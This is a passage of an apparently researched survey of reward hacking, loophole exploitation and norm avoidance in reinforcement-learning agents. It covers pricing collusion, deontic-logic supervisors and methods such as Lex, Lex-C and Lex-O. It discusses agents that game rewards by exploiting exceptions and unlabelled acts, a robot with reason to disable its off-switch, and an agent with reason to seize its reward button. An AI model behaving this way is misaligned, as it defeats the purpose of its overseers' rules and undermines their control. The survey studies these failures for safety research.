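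The main drawback of allowing only approved actions is that the agent can't do harmless things that nobody approved. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for a gatekeeper that checks programs written by an AI assistant. A program must never open a safe, must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received, and must eventually answer every customer. Checking a program against these rules requires reasoning about everything it might ever do. No finite rulebook can certify every safe program, so a gatekeeper that admits only certified programs must reject some safe ones.

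That theorem limits how useful a permitted list can be, but not how safe it is. Its safety depends on how well the designer describes each permitted act. "Deliver medicine by the outside route" also covers delivering it with a siren on, so a permission can have loopholes too, although there are fewer acts to check.

### The loophole principle

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) makes a broader claim that he calls the *loophole principle*. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring about some outcome, people will generally be unable to write rules that prevent it from bringing about that outcome or one that is "effectively equivalent".

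Russell applies this to a proposal by the logician Moshe Vardi. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, since it can't fetch coffee when it's off. Vardi suggests making the goal "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch". Russell replies that the robot could surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas, or zap anyone who came near it. He compares writing such prohibitions to trying to write tax law without loopholes, which people have failed to do for thousands of years.

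Legal liability may not solve the problem either. Russell imagines a robot that serves only its owner, who is legally liable for whatever it does. The robot then has an incentive to avoid detection when it delays planes or steals money. It would also do legal but unpleasant things, such as cutting in line at the supermarket. Russell thinks people tend to leave such loopholes alone because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or lack the ingenuity to find the loopholes. A learner trained on R_task − λω lacks that understanding unless it comes from another source, and better training makes the learner more ingenious.

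The principle is hard to test because of the words "sufficiently" and "generally". If an agent fails to find a loophole, a defender can say that it wasn't intelligent enough. The tax comparison also supports a weaker conclusion than Russell's, since governments do collect taxes under imperfect laws. Russell's solution is to build machines that have an incentive to defer to people, which is one version of the view that agents must learn what norms are for.

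### When raising a proxy can't do harm

Some researchers have made parts of this argument precise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a *proxy* reward, which the agent is trained on, with a true reward that reflects everything the designer wants. For a norm penalty, the proxy is R_task − λω, and the true reward also counts the harms that the list omits. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

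J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

where J is the expected return. An agent that moved from π to π′ would then raise its proxy return and lower its true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never make things worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. The true reward is 1 each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. One proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, and another rewards only the attic. The last row of the table adds a randomised policy.

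| Policy | True return | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic with probability 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks the first policy above the second, although the second is truly better. The two-room proxy scores these policies equally, and it never reverses the true ranking as long as each policy fixes which rooms the robot cleans. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the two-room proxy becomes hackable too, because it ranks the first policy above the third, which is truly better.

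This is an instance of a general theorem. If the agent can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random), then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose a third policy is as good as a 70% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but only as good as a 40% chance under the proxy. Tossing a coin that gives a 55% chance of the best policy is then worse than the third policy under the true reward but better under the proxy. The rewards avoid such conflicts only if the two percentages match for every policy, so they must rank all policies the same way.

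Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose each action using only the current state, and so can't remember an earlier random choice. The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly optimal return, or only nearly deterministic policies. An omission from a norm penalty therefore makes the reward hackable if it changes the ranking of even one pair of policies.

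The answer is different for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a small gridworld. Skalse and colleagues concluded that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. Each policy can be plotted as a point based on how often it is expected to take each action in each state, and the corrected theorem requires that these points don't all lie on one line. Having only two policies isn't enough, because any proxy that prefers one of them either agrees with the true reward completely or reverses it.

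Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the designer's list is one. In the cleaning example, the proxy could safely leave out one room but not two, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell whether their own omissions are safe.

The definition is so strict that it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only problem is some excellent behaviour that the proxy undervalues. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes that could solve climate change but is very unlikely to discover how. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which proposes another definition of reward hacking, calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues agree that it may be too strict and stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. They cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards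 for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five.

### What happens to the values a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine how bad the result can get when a robot's reward mentions only some of the L attributes of the world that people value. In their model, people always prefer more of each attribute, but limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. The robot keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as it can go.

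Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose diversity and well-being start high and no attribute can fall below 0.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
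|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the reward is a good guide to true utility, because revenue and engagement are scarce. After true utility peaks, it falls while the reward keeps rising. A designer who tested the system only in the early stages would have had good reason to trust the reward.

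Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its reward omits ends up at its minimum. In the example, this leaves people only 1.9 worse off than at the start, because no attribute can fall below 0. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if, in addition, an omitted attribute can fall far enough and any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable.

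In a smaller example, people value a + b, but the robot is rewarded for a alone, and the two attributes must satisfy 2^a + 2^b ≤ 2. Both start at 0. Raising a to 0.9 lowers b to −2.9, and raising a to 0.99 lowers b to −6.2. The robot's reward never reaches 1, but b can fall indefinitely unless it has a minimum.

The model also shows when changing the reward helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much utility people gain when the robot uses a little more of the limited resource on an attribute. At the start of the example, this gain is seven times as large for revenue and engagement as for diversity and well-being, so the designer should reward the first two. At the best point, the gain is equal for all four, and the designer should stop. Until then, the designer can guarantee improvement by always rewarding the attributes with the largest gains and updating the reward before the robot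 moves too far. This assumes that the robot never wastes resources. If it might, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

Norm penalties fit this model when obeying the spirit of the norm uses something the task also needs. The hospital's reward covers deliveries and the corridor but not the bedroom, and a quiet route takes more steps. If the quiet route were also the shortest, leaving the bedroom out of the reward would do no harm.

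Neither set of theorems predicts what a particular trained agent will do. Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmful improvement exists among the possible policies, but they don't estimate how likely training is to find it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually pushes its reward as high as possible. A real training run has a limited number of steps and may stop before the best point or settle on a mediocre policy. An agent that never tries a loophole won't learn that it raises the reward. These limits give designers some protection, but less as they train longer or use better algorithms.

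### Pricing agents that never agree

In an economics experiment, learners caused a harm without committing the act that the law forbids. Competition law mainly targets agreements between sellers to keep prices high. It generally tolerates *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learning agents would learn to collude tacitly by themselves.

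In the basic version, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. In every period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices, at the same time as the other, and receives its profit as its reward. Each seller remembers only the last pair of prices, so it has 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist would charge about 1.9. The sellers begin by choosing prices at random and gradually do so less often. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

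A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods in total. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, average Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. They then studied one combination in depth, with 1,000 sessions for each experiment.

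| Setting | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Sellers that care little about future profit (γ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row matters because such sellers have little reason to fear retaliation. Sellers with no memory, which cannot retaliate, also earned only modest extra profits. To look for retaliation directly, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and both then returned to high prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first ended up worse off. Calvano and colleagues concluded that each seller had learned to punish price cuts and that this kept prices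 high.

The letter of the law covers agreements, and its purpose is to protect buyers from high prices. The sellers never agreed to anything, so no penalty on agreements would have changed what they learned. But the experiment didn't include such a penalty, so it doesn't show that blocking explicit collusion makes learners move to tacit collusion.

The gap in the law is also partly deliberate. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities are lenient about tacit collusion partly because they think people find it extremely difficult and partly because good remedies are hard to devise. A list of forbidden acts that works for people may therefore need revision for learners with different abilities.

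### Disputes over the pricing result

Later researchers mostly accept that Q-learning sellers can reach high prices but disagree about when and why. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work by Abada and colleagues, who found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough. The survey also found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that prices become competitive when sellers meet opponents they didn't train with, or when their exploration favours low prices.

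Calvano and colleagues had already found that coordination depended on which sellers had trained together. When they matched trained sellers with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. It rose again as the sellers continued to learn, and their behaviour settled in less than a tenth of the time it had originally taken.

One explanation is that the sellers never learn that undercutting would be profitable. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has charged, so its other estimates can be out of date. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker and colleagues that trace high prices to this feature. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, which depends on punishment, and "spurious" collusion, in which the sellers fail to find a profitable price cut. It also proves, for any number of sellers,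 conditions under which high prices persist once exploration ends, and gives a minimum probability that such prices will emerge.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the original experiment and found the same high prices. It also confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable, in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, calculated against each partner's fixed strategy, raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stay high because the sellers never try the profitable deviation. In the original paper, Calvano and colleagues calculated that the sellers were forgoing only 0.2% on average by not playing a best response, which is hard to reconcile with the newer result.

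If Calvano and colleagues are right, the sellers found a sophisticated way to keep prices high, but if the 2026 replication is right, the harm came from weak search, and a better optimiser facing the same partner would have cut its price. In that case, the experiment would still show that learners can defeat a rule's purpose without breaking it, but not that they do so because they search thoroughly.

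Other work suggests that high prices don't require punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) challenges the prevailing view that only inferior algorithms reach high prices without threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies much simpler software, which estimates demand from past sales and then chooses the price that looks best. With a faulty model of demand, such programs can systematically produce high prices without learning any threats. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats collusion as one way of sustaining high algorithmic prices, which buyers pay whether or not there is collusion.

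Another objection was that learning took too long. In a typical case, convergence took about 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years if prices change once an hour, the average rate in a study of German petrol stations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) responds by using a more advanced method, soft actor-critic, which learned collusive pricing much faster in some runs. In those runs, each seller's strategy was also a best response to the other's, which supports the view that capable learners can find genuine collusion.

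There is also evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by different language models, summarises research on those petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This pattern fits tacit collusion, but firms rarely disclose how their software works, so we can't tell from it whether the programs learned as the simulated sellers did.

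Regulators could respond with a list of permitted conduct. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys families of algorithms that provably reach competitive prices, and discusses whether the law should restrict sellers to approved algorithms and how it could enforce this. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead obtain a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated market. They could then look for the harm directly, without having to find an agreement between sellers.

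### Learning from example patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, accepts the nearest unblocked strategy problem but proposes a different use for patches. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designer adds a rule against breaking white vases, so the robot breaks a blue one. When the designer adds a rule against breaking blue vases, it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat these rules as examples and work out what they have in common. It might then conclude that it shouldn't break any vases.

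Even the rule about white vases requires some generalisation, because it has to apply in every room and every kind of light. Armstrong hopes that an agent with enough varied examples could infer very different restrictions that people would have added, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

One way to build this would be to have the agent subtract penalties it predicts the designer would add. Suppose the hospital robot has seen only the corridor penalty, and thinks there is a probability p that the designer would also penalise the three bedroom cells. If it subtracts the expected penalty, the bedroom route is worth 6 − 60p, which is less than staying put once p exceeds 0.1. If it also thinks there is a probability q that the designer would reject a bell it rang itself, that trip is worth 5 − 40q, which is negative once q exceeds 0.125. The robot could avoid both loopholes without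 being certain about the designer's wishes. But it would still stay at the charging point, because predicting prohibitions doesn't make the outside route worthwhile.

Whether the agent predicts well depends partly on which explanation of the examples is simplest. A rule about vases is simpler than a separate rule for each colour of vase, and neural networks often generalise well. But sometimes the simplest explanation is wrong. If a person gives rewards by pressing a button, the simplest theory may be that reward comes from button presses, and an agent that learns this has a reason to take control of the button. Armstrong himself asks whether an agent can learn from patches without merely learning to manipulate the people who write them.

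Yudkowsky doubts that people could supply enough examples. A human listener already shares most of the values behind a request, so a few examples show what the speaker means. An agent without those values would have to learn many separate distinctions, and examples chosen by people are unlikely to cover them all.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also applies to rewards that an agent learns from examples. They consider such rewards almost certainly hackable, and advise designers to train a policy with them in a controlled setting and check it before release. An agent that optimises against its own predictions of what people would forbid may find acts where those predictions are wrong.

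## The view that norms can be written precisely enough

Researchers in normative reinforcement learning, which trains agents to follow explicit norms, have more faith in written rules. They think many loopholes appear because designers reduce a norm to a list of forbidden states and a numerical penalty. Laws and customs also have conditions, deadlines and exceptions, and some duties arise only after someone has broken another duty. These researchers use deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, to express such rules and work out when a violation has occurred.

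Better wording would close the loophole that lets the hospital robot lift the corridor ban by ringing the bell itself. If the ban lifted only when a patient rang, the robot would gain nothing by ringing and could still answer a real call without penalty. Implementing this rule would require some way to detect who rang.

### Norms with exceptions

In deontic logic, O(p) means that p is obligatory, F(p) that it is forbidden and P(p) that it is permitted. A norm can also have a condition, as in F(stop | on road), which forbids a vehicle from stopping while it is on the road. A permission that conflicts with a prohibition can act as an exception to it.

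Alcaraz calls a norm *defeated* when an exception to it applies. An agent that does what the norm forbids is always non-compliant, but it violates the norm only if no exception applies.

| | No exception applies | An exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does what the norm asks | Compliance | Compliance with a defeated norm |
| Agent does not | Violation | Non-compliance without violation |

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi may stop on the road to pick up a passenger, but not if there is a parking place nearby. The software represents this as a chain of arguments. "The vehicle is a taxi" attacks the ban on stopping, and "there is a parking place nearby" attacks the taxi argument, which restores the ban. The taxi company and the police can each supply arguments, so nobody has to write the whole rule alone.

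Deontic logic also has *constitutive norms*, which define what counts as what. For example, leaving a shop with an item without paying for it counts as stealing. Such definitions can help with near-equivalent acts. If the hospital defined "disturbing a patient" as driving within three metres of anyone asleep, one prohibition could cover both the corridor and the bedroom, but somebody would still have to write a definition that fits every ward.

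### Supervisors that label violations

Much of the work on turning these rules into a training signal comes from Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a *normative supervisor*, a program that checks the agent's conduct during training. It translates the current state and the applicable norms into a logical theory, and a theorem prover derives what follows. If the agent has violated a norm, it receives a punishment. The designer writes the norms but doesn't have to decide which actions to punish in each state. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, improves the supervisor's techniques because existing approaches could handle only some systems of norms.

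A supervisor can also act as a filter that lets the agent choose only from lawful actions. Alcaraz points out that an action may be lawful now but lead to a position where every option breaks a norm, and an agent that never learned to predict violations can't anticipate this. Labelling violations during training lets the agent learn which actions lead to them later.

### Compliance before reward

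An agent that can predict violations doesn't have to trade them against reward. In Alcaraz's design, which builds on Neufeld's, the agent learns two estimates for each action. Q_V is the expected number of violations, with each one counted as −1, and Q_R is the expected task reward. The agent keeps only the actions with the highest Q_V, then chooses the one among them with the highest Q_R. This is called *lexicographic selection* because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, by second letter only when their first letters match.

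Suppose a taxi is about to pick up a passenger in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h and there is a parking place nearby.

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive to the parking place at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The first step removes stopping on the road and driving at 70. The second step selects driving at 50, and would do so even if stopping on the road earned a reward of a million.

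Alcaraz objects to penalties because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and add no penalty for a second violation.

Strict priority therefore prevents open violations whenever a compliant option exists, but it doesn't close loopholes. If only the corridor were marked, the hospital robot would avoid it and go through the bedroom, because the supervisor would have nothing to label there.

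### Computing the penalty

Other researchers keep a single reward and calculate how large the penalty must be. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start with separate rewards for the agent's own objective and for ethical conduct. As *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains, their *ethical embedding* combines these into one reward, using the smallest ethical weight for which every optimal policy does as well as possible on the ethical objective. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), their later work handles several values by putting them in a fixed order in which the agent's own achievement never comes first.

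In the hospital, after the last patch, such a calculation would find the threshold of 3 per marked cell without trial and error. But the robot would still stay at its charging point, which breaks no norm. The guarantee applies to the ethical reward as written, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues still write by hand.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) replaces the handwritten reward with logical formulas. A restraining bolt, named after a science-fiction device that keeps robots obedient, gives the agent extra reward for satisfying an authority's requirements. The authority states these requirements in terms of a different set of features of the world from the one the agent observes.

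Rewarding compliance creates a loophole of its own. An agent technically complies with a conditional norm even when the condition doesn't hold, so it can prolong a task to collect more reward for compliance. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore punish violations instead. Their formulas describe how an agent breaks a norm. For an obligation to do α whenever β holds, the formula is

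♢(β ∧ ¬α)

which means "at some point, β is true and α is not". Similar formulas cover deadlines, such as a duty to reach the market before sunset. This change supports the case for better logic, since a more careful encoding removed a way to game the reward.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, made each norm a separate objective and ranked the norms. Their algorithm finds the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. They prove that a policy optimal under these penalties minimises violations of the most important norm, then of the next, and so on.

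One experiment simulated a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. When the only norm was to avoid dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out, because the route to the market went through a dangerous area. Adding a higher-ranked duty to reach the market before sunset solved this. The merchant then crossed that area but avoided a second one, although the route through it had more resources. Designers could deal with inactivity in the same way, by making the task itself a duty.

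The algorithm set the penalty at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The danger norm was less important, but it probably needed the larger penalty to outweigh those extra resources. A designer who guessed the penalties from the ranking would have given the market norm the larger one. But the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for only two norms on a small map.

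### Strict priority in a risky world

Giving a norm strict priority can make an agent useless when it can't eliminate the risk of violating that norm. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so if the risk in the garage is zero, the car will never leave, however small the risk on the road and however important the trip.

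They propose a weaker ranking, in which a large improvement on a minor norm can justify a slight increase in violations of a major one. Their method tries many combinations of penalties and scores the resulting policies by

average reward (as a share of the maximum) + Σ b^w × compliance

where w is a norm's rank, higher for more important norms, and compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm. A large b approaches strict priority. In one experiment, raising b brought marginal gains on the top norm and many more violations of the lower one.

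The weaker ranking brings back some of the trade-offs that strict priority was meant to remove. Alcaraz found the same with a tolerance margin. A taxi allowed one violation took a short cut across the pavement for extra reward, while one with no margin stayed on the road.

Neufeld and colleagues tested their method on the arcade game Pac-Man, using neural networks instead of a table of estimates. Without norms, agents trained by DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. Under a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts, they ate fewer than 0.01 per game. Their average score fell from 1,490 to 869, though they won more often. Agents can evidently learn to obey a written prohibition almost perfectly in a fairly complicated game.

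Another experiment added a more important duty to eat a ghost before the score reached 100. DQN agents broke this duty in 41% of games and ate fewer than 0.1 ghosts per game on average. So in about half of the games, they must have stayed below 100 points without eating a ghost, which breaks neither norm. This may have been poor learning, since they won only 18% of games while agents trained by another method won 82%. But the duty has a loophole, because an agent can comply without eating a ghost if it keeps its score below 100.

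### Norm avoidance

More expressive rules also give agents more ways to avoid norms, because agents may be able to exploit each exception. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a frequent problem for methods that teach agents norms, and Alcaraz's thesis develops the idea.

The earlier version of the vegan Pac-Man game, for example, has a self-defence exception for orange ghosts. The exception is reasonable if the ghost has cornered Pac-Man, but the supervisor also records no violation if Pac-Man approached the ghost. Even under strict priority, the best policy may therefore be to chase orange ghosts. An accurate theorem prover doesn't help, because it would correctly conclude that the exception applies.

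Alcaraz observed similar behaviour in a trained agent. The agent drove a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid, with strict priority for norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. Speeding was allowed if the taxi was running late, and the rules treated it as late whenever it had a passenger in the evening. In a version where waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi waited for evening so that it could drive fast. It earned the highest possible reward, 140.5, with no violations.

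Another example is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. If it waits at a stop, it picks up more passengers, which increases its reward, and it falls behind schedule. It can then speed to the next stop without violating the norm. If it had left on time, it could have arrived on time without speeding.

Deontic logicians discussed this problem in the 1990s. Alcaraz traces it to an example by Marek Sergot and Henry Prakken about rules for holiday cottages. One rule bans fences, and another requires any fence to be white. If the second rule is an exception to the first, an owner can escape the ban by painting the fence white. If it only limits the damage after a violation, a white fence is still a violation, though a lesser one. Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan later considered whether the agent controls the condition that triggers a rule. The tram controls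 its own lateness, for example, but not a fallen tree on the line.

### Responsibility for an exception

Alcaraz's definition applies when an agent does something a norm forbids while an exception is in force. This is norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control triggered the exception, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent triggered the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal in a compliant way, and could not have reached that goal without triggering it.

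Under the formal wording, a car is excused only if both excuses apply, so a car that drives around a fallen tree when there is no other route would be at fault. However, the explanation that follows the formal wording and the test cases both treat such a car as blameless.

To apply the definition, the agent has to know whether it caused the exception. It learns a third estimate, Q_D, for each norm. The signal D is −1 when an exception defeats the norm and 0 otherwise. The agent is responsible for the defeat of norm n if it takes action a in state s when some other available action x has

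Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

The tram is responsible for triggering the exception if it could have done something less likely to trigger it. When the tram can still leave on time, leaving has a Q_D of 0 and waiting until it is bound to be late has a Q_D of −1, so the tram is responsible if it waits. If a fallen tree makes the tram late whatever it does, every action has a Q_D of −1 and the tram is not responsible.

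The update rule for Q_D differs from ordinary Q-learning:

Q_D(s, a, n) ← Q_D(s, a, n) + α [ min( D, max Q_D(s′, a′, n) ) − Q_D(s, a, n) ]

The usual rule adds up future signals. A norm can stay defeated for many steps, so a sum would make a long journey look worse than a short one even if the agent had caused neither exception. Taking the minimum counts the defeat once, however long it lasts.

The agent records whether it was responsible for defeating a norm, then learns another estimate that counts non-compliance only with the norms it defeated. This lets it treat a tram delayed by a fallen tree differently from one that waited on purpose, even though both are equally late.

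### Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O

The three proposed methods use these estimates in strict order. Lex is the simplest, Lex-C adds a general preference for compliance, and Lex-O lets an agent benefit from an exception it triggered for a good reason.

| Priority | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewest violations | Fewest violations | Fewest violations |
| 2 | Least non-compliance with norms the agent defeated | Least non-compliance with norms the agent defeated | The same, but excused if the agent defeated the norm on a compliant path to a goal |
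| 3 | Most reward | Most goals reached | Most goals reached |
| 4 | | Least non-compliance of any kind | Least non-compliance of any kind |
| 5 | | Most reward | Most reward |

In the hospital example, the corridor and bedroom cells are marked and the bell exception is in place. Under all three methods, the robot rejects ringing the bell and then using the corridor, because it would have lifted the ban itself. Under Lex, it then stays put, which is worth 0, rather than taking the outside route, which is worth −2. Lex-C and Lex-O rank reaching goals above reward, so if the designer labels the delivery as a goal, the robot takes the outside route, which is what the hospital wanted and what no size of penalty achieved when the delivery was worth 10.

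But suppose a patient has rung the bell. Lex uses the corridor, as the designer intended. Lex-C and Lex-O still take the outside route, because it complies with the ban and reaches the goal. The patient waits 12 steps instead of 4. Lex-C and Lex-O treat every exception as a last resort, which is more appropriate for self-defence than for answering a nurse call.

### The test on six cases

Alcaraz tested the methods on six environments, each with a few states and no randomness. The first two cases involve a self-driving car that may drive on the pavement only if something has blocked the road. In the next two, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It can qualify by deliberately using slightly less, then store what it buys until prices rise. Case 4 adds a goal of sharing energy with neighbours, which also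 leaves the household short. The last two cases use the tram, and case 6 adds a goal of serving a busy stop.

| Case | Correct behaviour | Highest reward | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road blocked, no detour | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Road blocked, detour available | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Electricity | Use the optimal amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
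| 4. Electricity with sharing | Share with neighbours, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Tram | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Tram at a busy stop | Wait for passengers, then keep to the speed limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Lex fails case 2 because the car didn't cause the blockage, so nothing discourages the car from using the pavement when a detour exists. In case 4, Lex and Lex-C share energy but don't buy any afterwards, although the household had a good reason for running short. Alcaraz considers buying acceptable in this case and recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. If buying is judged unacceptable, Lex-C would get all six cases right.

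The policy with the highest reward is a weak baseline. In cases 3, 4 and 6 it openly violates the norm, which an agent that strictly ranks violations above reward would already avoid. A fairer comparison would be with such an agent that doesn't consider responsibility. The results don't include one, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the new estimates. Case 5 is the clearest success, since the policy with the highest reward waits and then speeds, while the agent leaves on time under all three methods.

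### Limits of the methods

With so few states, an agent can try everything many times and learn almost exact estimates. Randomness makes responsibility harder to judge. In a Pac-Man maze where ghosts wander at random, most moves slightly change the chance of meeting an orange ghost. Any action with a lower Q_D than another counts against the agent, so Pac-Man could become responsible for an encounter merely by going after nearby food. It might then refuse to defend itself, even though the exception was meant to permit self-defense. Small errors in the estimates could have the same effect. Alcaraz acknowledges that the correct path may differ in a random environment and suggests a tolerance margin, which would permit some norm avoidance.

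Lex-C and Lex-O also need the designer to label the states in which the agent achieves its goals. These states are easy to label for a delivery task but harder for an assistant with open-ended work. Lex doesn't need these labels, but it doesn't prevent inactivity.

None of the methods detects a near-equivalent act that nobody labelled. If the hospital labels only the corridor, the bedroom route involves no violation, no exception and no non-compliance. It also reaches the goal and earns the most reward, so agents using Lex, Lex-C or Lex-O all take it. The methods address exceptions that an agent triggers on purpose, but they depend on the norm already covering the right acts.

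In the thesis, Alcaraz considers the objection that designers should simply write better norms and calls it implausible, because serious design flaws have often gone unnoticed in computing. According to the summary, the thesis's methods eliminated norm avoidance in the experiments, but Alcaraz accepts in the chapter on future work that no existing method can guarantee this.

The thesis also leaves open how a machine could tell a true exception from a rule that only limits the damage after a violation, as in the cottage example. Alcaraz doubts that computation can easily settle this without more expert knowledge. Other definitions of responsibility might suit legal settings better. The methods consider only one agent at a time, so several agents could cooperate to avoid their norms. For example, two hospital robots on neighbouring wards could each ring the bell on the other's ward. Under Lex,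 neither would be responsible for lifting its own ban, and both could use their corridors.

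## The view that all side effects should be penalised

The methods above work only if somebody has marked the right acts. Some researchers would rather stop naming forbidden acts and charge the agent for any change it makes beyond what its task needs. A designer could then protect vases and sleeping patients without having thought of either. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

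r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the *baseline* state it is compared with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of this *impact penalty*. The formula resembles R_task − λω, but d isn't based on a list of violations.

Many tasks require some change, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the size of the reward to separate intended effects from side effects. The large reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for broken eggs, but the few steps saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. An absolute ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette, however large its reward.

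### The choice of baseline

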